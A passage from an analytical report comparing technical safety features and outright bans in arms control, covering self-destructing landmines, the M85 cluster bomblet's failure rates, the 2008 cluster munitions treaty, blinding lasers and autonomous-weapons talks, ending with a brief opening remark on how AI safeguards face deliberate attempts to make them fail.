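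The reported deaths don't show whether the self-destruct mechanism works. Gator mines stay live for up to 15 days, and picking one up before its timer runs out can kill a villager even if the timer works perfectly. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch pointed out that self-destruction can itself kill, because the mine may blow up beside someone who doesn't know it is there. Only mines that remained after their set time would be evidence of unreliability, and an investigator could identify those only by knowing when the mines fell and how long their timers were set for.

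### Ukraine's suspension and five departures

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the ban until the end of its war with Russia. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member at war cannot withdraw until the war is over. Ukraine relied instead on a general rule of treaty law that can excuse a state from its obligations after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had joined the ban trusting Russia's 1994 promise not to attack.

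The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the treaty was written precisely for war. This is the stronger argument, because the negotiators in Oslo had considered whether a country under attack should be free to leave and had decided that it should not, though Ukraine could hardly have foreseen an invasion on this scale. Abramson reports that in December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, the other members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

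Five other countries withdrew in the way the treaty permits. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland announced similar plans in April. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The remaining members expressed "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak.

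Some of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that anti-personnel mines were not a critical capability. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said in January 2024 that more effective weapons were available and that mines did little against mechanised infantry. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself within the treaty. Three months later the ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice". The governments may have had secret assessments that supported the change, since Finland, for one, did not publish its review. But the public record suggests that they wanted the option of using these mines and had no specific military need that only these mines could meet.

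Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce anti-personnel mines, and Estonia and Latvia intend to acquire them. Polish officials have discussed a million mines for the borders with Russia and Belarus. It is unclear whether any of the five countries wants persistent mines or only ones that switch themselves off.

All five still belong to Amended Protocol II, which allows them to lay persistent mines by hand in guarded areas. A government that expects an invasion but doesn't know when may prefer persistent mines, because a 30-day mine is useful only if soldiers can lay it just before the attack. But persistent minefields have to be guarded around the clock, and Kalniņš had argued for staying in the mine ban treaty partly because this would take too many soldiers in peacetime.

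## Cluster munitions and other weapons that faced the same choice

Ten years after negotiators in Oslo refused to exempt self-destructing mines from a ban, many of the same governments refused to exempt self-destructing cluster bomblets. They did exempt a few types of more advanced weapon, on conditions that included a self-destruct mechanism. Governments have also tried to write design rules for sea mines, anti-vehicle mines, lasers and autonomous weapons, with mixed results.

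### The proposed fix for duds

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions, often called bomblets. Armies value these weapons for attacking airfields, tank columns and other targets spread over a wide area. An attack near a village is likely to hit people who live there, and bomblets that fail to explode can kill for years afterwards.

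Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, points out that a bomblet that kills a farmer after a war has malfunctioned, because it should have exploded on landing, whereas a mine that does so has worked as designed, because it is meant to explode when a person touches it. A perfectly reliable bomblet would leave no danger behind, so a technical solution looked more promising for cluster munitions than for mines.

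The problem became urgent after Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. UN officials estimated that Israel had fired four million bomblets, most of them in the last three days of the war, and that about a million had not exploded. Deminers later halved the estimate of unexploded bomblets. By January 2009 the duds had killed or injured 320 civilians and deminers. In November 2006 the members of the CCW failed to agree to negotiate new rules for cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere, as Canada had done for mines.

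Almost all the governments that accepted were ready to give up old cluster munitions without self-destruct mechanisms. They disagreed about the newer ones, which at least 22 countries held. Britain proposed banning only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism. Other governments wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. Manufacturers and several governments said tests had already shown failure rates below 1 or 2%.

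### How the M85 performed in tests and in Lebanon

Much of the argument was about the M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet weighing about 290 grams, which was widely considered the most reliable of its kind. Its manufacturer claimed that only 0.06% became hazardous duds. British forces fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared such claims with the results of firing trials in Norway and with the duds that deminers were finding in Lebanon. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid on cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the push for a treaty, paid for the study.

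An M85 has to arm before its self-destruct mechanism can work. When the shell opens, a ribbon on the bomblet unfurls and unscrews a striker, which frees a small metal slide. The bomblet's spin throws the slide into the armed position, and this movement also lights a slow-burning delay. If the bomblet hits the ground without exploding, the delay should set off the detonator a few seconds later.

This design can correct only some failures. If the ribbon tears off or the slide jams, the bomblet never arms and cannot self-destruct. If the detonator is faulty, self-destruct fails too, because it uses the same detonator. The M85 also has no battery that would eventually run down and disable it.

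In 2006 Norway fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 M85 bomblets, at a flat field of hard gravel. They left 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. That was close to the proposed 1% limit, but the self-destruct mechanism contributed little to the result. Nearly all the armed bomblets exploded when they hit the ground, so the mechanism was needed in only 35 of them, and it worked in 26. Without it there would have been 130 duds, or 1.38%.

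In Lebanon, the researchers examined six places where M85s had fallen. At three of them, they found enough casings and other shell parts to estimate how many shells had opened normally.

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian range, weaker gun charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian range, stronger gun charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, east of Aytarun | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
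| Lebanon, south-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three Lebanese sites together had 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or 10.7%, almost ten times the rate in the Norwegian trials. The 10.7% figure probably overstates the average for Lebanon, because the researchers could only learn of a site if somebody had found duds there.

That bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If bomblets failed independently at the Norwegian rate, only about one shell in 60,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at Bafliyah did. The researchers also left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds.

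It is less clear why the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, although King and colleagues doubted that age mattered much. Israeli gunners may have used stronger charges, which spin the shell faster and damage more bomblets as they leave it. Other conditions were favourable, with trained crews, good weather and mostly hard ground. The M85 still failed much less often than the older American bomblets used in the same war, but King and colleagues could not determine whether the self-destruct mechanism or better manufacturing was the reason.

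The manufacturer's figure of 0.06% covered only armed duds, on the theory that unarmed ones were harmless. But about half the M85 duds in Lebanon were armed, which implies an armed-dud rate of around 5%, about 80 times the manufacturer's figure. Unarmed duds could also explode. Norwegian scientists put 93 of them in cement mixers for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen exploded, though the scientists had expected none to.

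The cement mixer results also cast some doubt on the American claim that the Gator duds in Kuwait were harmless because they had never activated. The comparison is loose, since a Gator needs electricity to fire and an M85 does not.

Even at the proposed limit of a 1% failure rate, the four million bomblets fired into Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

### The exemption in the 2008 treaty

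Borrie (2008) writes in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that the M85 study made a strong impression when it was presented to governments in Vienna in December 2007. By then the governments had split into two camps. Several military allies of the United States, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, wanted to keep some of their weapons. A large group, mostly of developing countries, wanted no exemptions for explosive submunitions, and the organisers nicknamed its members the "teetotallers".

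The organisers had first promised to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", but they left those words out of the draft definition. The draft therefore covered every weapon that scattered explosive submunitions unless the weapon's supporters could justify excluding it. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?*, describes this as essentially reversing the burden of proof. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on the definition, questioned governments about the humanitarian effects of each proposed exclusion and often asked King for a technical opinion.

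On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. Under Article 2(2)(c), a weapon does not count as a cluster munition if it meets all five conditions in the table. The M85 shell used in Lebanon meets none of them.

| Condition | What it is for | M85 shell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Limits the area under attack | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Stops makers from shrinking submunitions to scatter more of them | 0.29 kg |
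| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Replaces scattering with aiming | No sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Destroys submunitions that have not exploded | Burning delay, not electronic |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Disables a submunition if self-destruct fails | None |

The limit on numbers keeps a single shell or bomb from covering a village with bomblets. Norway proposed the minimum weight, with support from France and the campaigners. It ruled out small bomblets like the M85, even in a shell that held only nine of them.

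The third condition is the biggest change from an ordinary cluster munition. Each submunition must detect and attack a particular object, such as a tank, instead of exploding wherever it lands. But the treaty does not require the sensor to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. A submunition that misidentified a bus as an armoured personnel carrier could still meet the condition.

The last two conditions require the same two mechanisms as the 1996 standard for scattered mines, but without its reliability percentages. King and colleagues had argued that outsiders could not check compliance with a maximum failure rate, because governments rarely publish their test data and no trial can reproduce every battlefield. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions much more easily. The drawback is that the treaty sets no minimum reliability for either mechanism, only an aim for the five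 conditions as a whole, "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

Very few weapons meet all the treaty's conditions for exemption. Docherty names the German SMArt 155, the French and Swedish BONUS and the discontinued American SADARM, each of which carries two submunitions. The American CBU-97 also has sensors that detect vehicles, but nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Cluster munitions* explains that the treaty bans it because it doesn't meet every condition. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) notes that France withdrew its self-destructing F.1 bomblet from service in connection with signing the treaty.

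### Why this exemption succeeded

The exemption the United States sought for mines in 1997 would have limited how long a mine could kill, but not whom it could kill before then. By contrast, three of the five conditions in the cluster munitions treaty deal with harm during the attack. Weapons that met these conditions were already in production, unlike the combatant-only mines that Australia had wanted to exempt in Oslo.

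The exemption was also much narrower than the American proposal in Oslo, which would have protected mines that the United States held in the millions. Of the three weapons that Docherty names, only SADARM had been used in combat, in Iraq in 2003, so the treaty still banned the types that had been killing civilians.

The governments that wanted the exemption were also prepared to join the treaty. France and Germany could keep their sensor-guided weapons and give up their other cluster munitions. The United States, which had asked for most of the exceptions in Oslo, stayed away from the Dublin talks but lobbied its allies.

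Docherty, who had lobbied for the treaty, stresses that Article 2(2)(c) does not make any cluster munition acceptable, because a weapon that meets its conditions is not legally a cluster munition. This wording probably made the clause easier for opponents of exemptions to accept, but the legal classification makes no difference to the people under attack.

### The American 1% policy and the treaty in 2026

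The United States preferred a technical standard. In June 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The limit applied only to submunitions that had armed, so about nine in ten of the M85 duds in Norway and half of those in Lebanon would not have counted.

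American diplomats also tried to negotiate a CCW protocol restricting some types of cluster munition. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* warned that the talks might lapse at the end of 2011, and they ended that year without agreement.

The Pentagon abandoned the 2018 deadline in November 2017 because it did not have enough replacements that met the standard. It allowed commanders to keep using the old weapons until it did. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells with a stated dud rate of up to 2.35%. The Pentagon had nearly ten years to find safer weapons, but the standard was only a national policy, so the Pentagon could drop it when the deadline became hard to meet.

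The treaty has been more effective among its members. None of the 112 has been confirmed to have used, made or transferred cluster munitions since joining, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2026). Members have destroyed 179 million submunitions. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

Countries outside the treaty still use cluster munitions widely. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in the coalition's latest reporting period. The coalition also found new production in nine countries, including Israel, which won a contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States.

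Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, of whom 927 were in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117. Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would have prevented only about one casualty in nine that year. The share would be higher over a longer period, since leftover submunitions keep killing people after the attacks stop, as they still do in Laos more than 50 years after they were dropped.

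### Sea mines that had to become harmless

Governments required naval mines to disable themselves long before mines had electronic timers. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Drifting mines had sunk neutral merchant ships during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

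The rule had large gaps. Countries whose mines did not yet meet it promised only to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applied only if every country in a war had joined it. Russia had not, so the convention was not formally binding in the First World War.

Both sides laid sea mines in huge numbers in the two world wars. Many broke loose, and some washed up live on the beaches of neutral countries. In 1939 Germany began to use magnetic mines, which a ship can set off without contact. The convention did not apply to them because it covered only contact mines. The wars are poor evidence on whether a one-hour mechanism could have worked, because governments were never under much pressure to install one. But they illustrate how easily a rule written for one type of fuze can become outdated.

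### Anti-vehicle mines: no standard and no ban

The CCW talks on anti-vehicle mines are the clearest example of a technical standard failing even when no ban was competing with it. The proposals would have required these mines to be detectable, with a signal equivalent to at least 8 grams of iron, and limited how long scattered mines could stay active.

These requirements were modest. As the United States explained in its 2002 paper, no government would have had to destroy or modify its stockpile or dig up mines already in the ground. Hand-laid mines would not have needed timers, and the reliability limits would have been the same as those for anti-personnel mines.

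CCW members still could not agree, and the talks ended without a protocol in November 2006, at the same conference that failed to start negotiations on cluster munitions. The main producers had accepted a technical standard for anti-personnel mines, but in these talks even a cheap and limited one failed under the CCW's consensus rule.

Norway announced its separate talks on cluster munitions on the last day of that conference, but no government did the same for anti-vehicle mines, which many armies considered essential, as they had in 1997. Most anti-vehicle mines are therefore still covered only by the weak rules of 1996.

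### Blinding lasers

CCW members banned blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, at the same Vienna conference where their talks on mines broke down. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, although these lasers can also damage eyes.

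The ban on blinding lasers depends on what a laser is designed to do, so a manufacturer could try to evade it by claiming another purpose. The ICRC had the same worry about the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The risk is smaller with lasers, because a laser built to blind soldiers at long range needs features that a range-finder does not need.

The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) attributes the ban's success to governments acting before these weapons were in general use. Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues instead that outright bans in the CCW have mostly covered weapons that armies did not want anyway.

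Bruun's explanation is a little too strong. A Chinese company was marketing a portable blinding laser in 1995, and the US Army had been developing a laser weapon that could blind people until the Pentagon cancelled it that October. But no army had built its plans around such weapons, so they were much easier to give up than mines. The two explanations are hard to separate, because armies can usually do without a weapon they have not yet adopted.

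### Autonomous weapons

Bruun defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select a target and apply force without further human intervention. That definition seems to include the sensor-guided submunitions that the cluster munitions treaty exempts. After a gun crew fires the shell, each submunition finds a vehicle and attacks it without anyone approving the target. Governments treated this ability as a safety feature in 2008 because it let submunitions aim at targets instead of scattering, but it is the reason for concern in the current talks on autonomous weapons.

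CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Many now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some systems and restrict the rest, but they have not agreed on what belongs in each tier. One common proposal is to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. In early 2026 one delegation also wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

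The second tier would allow other autonomous weapons with restrictions. Those Bruun describes include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. Operators would also need training. Her list does not include self-destruct or self-deactivation. An army could use either mechanism to enforce a time limit, as with scatterable mines, but it could also rely on an operator to recall the weapon or switch it off.

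Most of these restrictions govern how soldiers use a weapon, not how manufacturers build it. Some delegations wanted more about the technology itself. Reaching Critical Will reports complaints that the chair's draft had dropped previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The Lieber Institute's article recommends requiring fail-safes and logs that would help investigators establish what a weapon had done.

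The legal status of the rules has been as contentious as their content. The expert group's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). By November 2025, 46 countries considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. The ICRC (2026) urged governments to begin negotiating a new protocol at the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

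The conference agreed to less than that. On 21 November 2026, it asked governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a new law and that seven countries had pushed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to American as well as Russian opposition.

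Governments have two years to draw up the text. The conference president said the work would establish which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, according to Sputnik's *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), a Russian state media report. All 128 members must agree on the outcome, so Russia or the United States could still block binding rules. The Lieber Institute's article suggests that supporters may have to negotiate elsewhere, as happened with mines and cluster munitions. There appear to be enough supporters to do this, but the resulting treaty would probably not bind the countries whose objections held up the talks in Geneva.

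## What decided between safety features and bans

In May 1996 governments wrote a technical standard for self-destructing anti-personnel mines, and in September 1997 many of the same governments banned those mines. Neither the mines nor the public evidence about their timers changed in those sixteen months. Something else must explain the change in policy, perhaps who was negotiating, under what rules, or what they thought the problem was. Comparing other weapons helps to separate these possibilities.

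### Four accounts of why states give up weapons

Scholars have mostly asked why states ban some weapons and keep others, a slightly different question from why states prefer a ban to a safety feature. Their accounts are still the best place to start.

The political scientist Richard Price, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), credited campaigners with changing what governments considered acceptable. They spread information about mine victims and built networks that included people inside governments. They also linked a ban on mines to older rules, such as the duty to spare civilians, and pressed governments to explain in public why they still needed mines. Many armies became ashamed to hold a weapon that most had treated as ordinary.

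The legal scholar Crootof (2015) compared nine attempts to ban or restrict weapons and types of warfare, from crossbows to blinding lasers. She looked for traits that make a ban likely both to pass and to limit the weapon's use, and found eight:

- The weapon causes needless suffering.
- It is inherently indiscriminate.
- It is not very effective.
- Armies have other ways to do the same job.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
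- An earlier rule covers the weapon or something like it.
- The public and campaigners care about it.
- Enough states commit themselves, including those that make and use the weapon.

Crootof did not rank the traits, but she noticed that most failed bans targeted weapons that were both very effective and hard to replace. The last trait, support from enough of the right states, explains less than the others because a ban with that support is already partly successful.

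In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, sorted weapons into those that tolerate legal limits and those that resist them. His criteria were how effective, new, widely deployed, disruptive to the balance of power and notorious a weapon is, and whether army doctors can treat its wounds in the usual way. He thought effectiveness might matter most. He also pointed out that a weapon can resist a ban while tolerating limits on its use.

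*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) offers a simpler scheme. States want to control a weapon when it seems more horrible than useful. Control is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can follow it, others can check that they do, and few countries have to agree. The paper argues that armies at war restrain themselves because they fear retaliation in kind, not because they fear disapproval.

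### Where the accounts fit and fail

Anti-personnel mines are hard for Crootof and Watts to explain. Armies had deployed them widely, many officers thought them useful, and military surgeons knew how to treat the blast and fragment wounds they caused. Both scholars recognized the difficulty. Watts concluded that patient lobbying can make a weapon so notorious that its reputation outweighs all other factors. Crootof called the mine ban a possible exception to the rule that effective weapons survive, and cited the American promise of 2014 to stop producing or acquiring banned mines. That evidence is weaker now, because the United States dropped the policy in 2020, restored it, and dropped it again in 2025.

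Watts better explains which states joined which agreements. He would expect states that have invested heavily in a weapon to accept limits on it more readily than a ban, and China, Russia and the United States accepted the 1996 standard but refused the 1997 treaty. Anti-vehicle mines fit this pattern less well. Armies had deployed them just as widely, but CCW members could not agree on even modest limits for them.

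Nuclear weapons show that such predictions need to specify whether a ban counts as a success if the states with the weapons don't join. In 2015 Crootof wrote that a ban on nuclear weapons still seemed out of reach. Governments adopted one two years later, though no state that has nuclear weapons has signed it, as Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* points out. Her prediction held only for the states with the weapons, since others went ahead without them. The mine ban also went ahead without several major powers, but many of the states that joined it had mines to give up.

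Scharre and Lamberth anticipated the recent withdrawals from the mine ban in 2022, when they wrote that other countries might look at Ukraine and wonder whether the goodwill earned by membership was worth giving up a useful weapon for defending their borders. The five states that have left since then are all close to Russia, which never joined, so their restraint was not leading Russia to do the same. Fear of retaliation does not explain American behaviour well, though. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines in Afghanistan and Iraq because it had little use for them there, even though its enemies were planting improvised ones in large numbers.

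### The cases side by side

The table compares five decisions on the factors that might explain them. It omits autonomous weapons because governments have not yet decided what to do about them. It also omits the 1907 rules on sea mines because they predate the modern campaigns and forums.

| | Anti-personnel mines, 1996 | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Anti-vehicle mines, 2006 | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
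|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Technical standard | Ban, no exemption for timers | Ban, narrow exemption | No new rule | Ban |
| Evidence on the feature's reliability | Official claims | Official claims | Tests and battlefield counts | Tests and battlefield counts | No feature proposed |
| Feature reduces harm in normal use | No | No | Partly | No | No feature proposed |
| Military need | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | High | Low |
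| One state could block | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main framing | Technical | Humanitarian | Humanitarian | Technical | Humanitarian |
| Outsiders can spot a breach | Rarely | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely | Partly |
| Feature favours richer armies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No feature proposed |

Some of these entries are matters of record, such as whether one state could block a decision, and others are judgements. Military need is "high" where many governments would have left the talks rather than give up the weapon, as they would have over anti-tank mines in 1997. It is "disputed" where officers or allied governments disagreed in public, and "low" where no army had built its plans around the weapon. The framing is "technical" if delegates spent most of their effort on percentages, deadlines and detectability, and "humanitarian" if the talks started from what the weapon did to its victims.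 A breach is easy to spot if someone who finds the weapon can tell that it broke the rule without knowing its failure rate or its designers' intentions.

### Reliability and the harm a feature leaves

The detailed American study of duds in Kuwait cannot have influenced the decision at Oslo, because it appeared in 2002, five years later. Delegates at Oslo had official test claims and a good deal of suspicion. Knowing about the duds would have given them another reason to refuse the exemption. But their main objection was to what a mine does while it is live, and proof that the timers never failed would not have answered it, so the outcome would probably have been the same either way.

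Reliability mattered more for cluster munitions, where governments had the evidence before they adopted the treaty in Dublin. Less than six months earlier, they had seen a study showing that the Israeli M85 bomblet had a high failure rate in Lebanon. If the M85 had done as well there as on the Norwegian test range, Britain and others would have had a much better chance of keeping bomblets that self-destruct.

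Even a reliable bomblet might not have satisfied everyone. Scharre and Lamberth write that the problem with cluster munitions is the duds, not the wide scatter itself, and that bomblets with a very low dud rate would in theory be safe. The treaty's drafters evidently disagreed, since three of their five conditions for an exemption limit what happens during the attack. In 2025, attacks caused far more casualties than leftover bomblets did, which supports the drafters' view.

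All four weapons can cause terrible harm when they work as intended, so that alone cannot explain why governments treated them differently. The proposed safety features differed in how much of this harm they would remove. A timer on a mine removes none of it until the timer runs out. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons that have sensors and few submunitions, because these features remove some of the harm from the start. But governments accepted the timer in 1996, when any agreement needed the consent of states that wanted to keep their mines. A weapon's critics seem to accept a safety feature only if it protects people during normal use, while its owners do not require this, so the outcome depends on whose agreement is necessary.

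### Military need and the power to block

The rows on military need and on blocking explain more of the outcomes together than either does alone. When any single state could block a decision, governments banned blinding lasers, which no army relied on, set a standard for anti-personnel mines, whose value was in dispute, and did nothing about anti-vehicle mines, which armies considered essential. When no state could block a decision, they banned both of the weapons whose value was in dispute.

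Scharre and Lamberth call the CCW "extremely weak" because it can decide only on the minimum that all its members accept. That minimum can still be a complete ban, as in the laser protocol. This ban was easier to agree on because armies gave up so little. Soldiers may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy only temporarily, to much the same effect.

Anti-personnel mines had partial substitutes too, including the Claymore when a soldier fires it by hand, but nothing else did the job of an anti-tank mine as cheaply. If the governments in Oslo had considered both types equally necessary, there would probably have been no ban, or one that included the American exemption. This factor has the most direct evidence, because the governments concerned told the other negotiators what they would not give up.

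The effect of the voting rule is harder to isolate. Under consensus, the United States could have insisted on its exemption in Oslo, and the other governments would have had to accept it, abandon the treaty or start again without the Americans. But a majority vote in Geneva in May 1996 would probably not have produced a ban, since the conference president thought most states still opposed it. Support had to grow first, from 14 governments in September 1995 to the 97 that signed the Brussels Declaration in June 1997.

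The rule also resulted partly from that support, because only states that had endorsed a ban could vote in Oslo. Two-thirds of a differently chosen group might well have agreed to the American exemption.

### What campaigners added

Civil society campaigns are the most convincing explanation for why support for a landmine ban grew so quickly, from 14 governments to 97. Mines were no more dangerous in 1997 than in 1995, and nobody had invented a replacement. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) calls civil society "the driving force" behind the bans on blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, since it helped to found the landmine campaign, but Watts, who writes as a military lawyer, also gives the campaigners much of the credit.

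First for mines and then for cluster munitions, the campaigners helped shift the burden of proof from governments that wanted a stricter rule to governments that wanted an exception. This closely matches Price's account. The shift also weakened a habit Watts describes, in which diplomats deferred to the officers on their delegations, who tended to accept weapons that resembled familiar ones.

Campaigning alone is not enough to make armies give up a weapon. Campaigners also objected to anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off, and activists had opposed nuclear weapons for decades without persuading the armies that had them. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause 2014) lists uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, money and well-chosen partners among the ingredients of success. Uncertainty about policy may explain why the two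 types of mine were treated differently. Retired American generals said publicly that they could do without anti-personnel mines, while governments had little doubt that they needed anti-tank mines.

Chance may have helped the ban. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby count the media attention that followed among the reasons for the conference's success, along with the skill of its chairman, Jacob Selebi. The majority for a ban had already formed by June, so neither factor can explain it, but both may have made it harder for governments to give way to the United States in September.

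Stigma can result from a ban as well as cause one. Crootof notes that many people credit the 1997 mine treaty with making mines less acceptable, and that military manuals now describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate rather than because a treaty forbids them. Measurements of how much governments disapprove of mines today therefore partly reflect the effect of the treaty.

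### Did the 1996 standard prepare the way?

All six arms treaties that Project Ploughshares examined followed weaker agreements. The 1996 standard preceded the mine ban, and a 2003 CCW protocol on clearing unexploded munitions preceded the ban on cluster munitions. If weaker rules lead to stronger ones, governments that oppose a ban risk bringing one about when they offer a technical standard instead.

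The pattern of mild rules coming before bans is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments adopt a mild rule first for nearly every weapon that causes alarm, including those they never ban. The 1996 protocol also covered anti-vehicle mines, but no stronger rule on them followed. States also banned blinding lasers without any earlier agreement on lasers.

For anti-personnel mines, the talks probably did help bring about a ban, though not because the standard worked as a first step. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the talks brought together campaigners and the 14 governments that wanted a ban, and the two groups met on the sidelines to plan what to do next. The disappointing result then gave those governments a reason to leave. Without the talks, a ban might have come several years later, or perhaps not at all if the opportunity had passed.

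### Visible breaches and unequal access

A ban is easier to police than a standard. Under a ban, anyone who finds and identifies an anti-personnel mine laid by a member's soldiers has evidence of a breach. Under the 1996 rules, that person would also need to know how the mine was delivered, whether it had a timer, and how often timers of that model failed.

Negotiators discussed verification mostly as a question about inspections. Maslen and Herby describe a meeting of 121 countries in Bonn in April 1997, where some wanted a detailed inspection system like those in disarmament treaties and others thought a clear rule mattered more. The ICRC suggested an independent body to investigate credible reports of mine use, but it urged governments not to delay the ban over verification, since most armies had respected earlier humanitarian bans without it.

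The landmine treaty exempted anti-handling devices because many governments insisted on keeping anti-tank mines. Ease of checking did not decide the outcome, since it is at least as hard for an outsider to judge whether such a device responds only to intentional disturbance as whether a mine has a timer. Checking had more influence on the wording of the cluster munitions treaty, where negotiators chose criteria based on number and weight over a maximum failure rate, but the decision to ban most cluster munitions did not depend on it.

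Scharre and Lamberth make the related argument that complete bans survive wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Their examples include submarines. A 1936 agreement required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, although submarines had no room for extra people and depended on staying hidden. According to Crootof, every country with submarines except Japan broke the rule in the Second World War.

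This argument weakens the case for safety features less than it first appears. The submarine rule required a captain to risk his own vessel during battle, whereas a timer built into a mine at the factory works without any action by the soldier who fires it. The comparison fits the other half of the 1996 standard better, since fences and guards around persistent mines depend on soldiers under pressure. It also applies to a government deciding in wartime whether to buy mines with timers, as the appeal for 3D-printed mines in Ukraine suggests.

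Unequal access seems to have mattered least. Poorer countries reasonably complained in 1996 that the standard favoured expensive mines. Yet a conference with many developing countries adopted the cluster munitions treaty, which exempts only a few advanced weapons with sensors, which most of its members could never afford. The developing countries had wanted no exemption at all but accepted a narrow one. In Oslo, deaths on their own land motivated the African states more than resentment did.

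### How much five decisions can prove

With seven possible causes and five outcomes, several explanations will fit equally well. The talks where no state had a veto also had a humanitarian framing, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which of the two mattered more. The talks on blinding lasers were the only ones that combined a humanitarian framing with a veto, and armies had little to lose from a ban on those weapons.

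The cases are not independent either. Governments agreed the laser ban and bargained over mines at the same conference in Vienna. Many of the campaigners and diplomats who worked on mines later worked on cluster munitions, using the mine treaty as a model. Scharre and Lamberth think the mine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible. If so, the cluster munitions ban is weaker evidence of what causes bans in general than an independent ban would be.

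The cases in the table are also biased toward famous ones, as are Crootof's, which she drew from the most frequently cited bans. If armies adopted a safety feature without an argument, there would be no conference records and no campaign, so nobody would think to compare it with mines. The table may therefore make bans look more common, and technical fixes less successful, than they are.

Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities can outweigh all the factors he lists. This is honest, but it makes his account hard to refute, like any explanation that adds a new factor whenever a case doesn't fit.

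The most useful case for judging safety features would be a weapon that armies want, with a feature known to spare civilians while the weapon is live, discussed in talks where no single government could block the result. There has been no such case. Australia's proposal in Oslo came closest, but the mine it described did not exist.

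## How safety features in AI models and chips work and fail

A mine's self-destruct timer may fail because a part is faulty or the mine lands badly, but nobody is trying to make it fail. Many people try to make AI safeguards fail, and most of them can keep trying for as long as they like. A low failure rate is therefore much less reassuring for an AI model than for a mine's timer.

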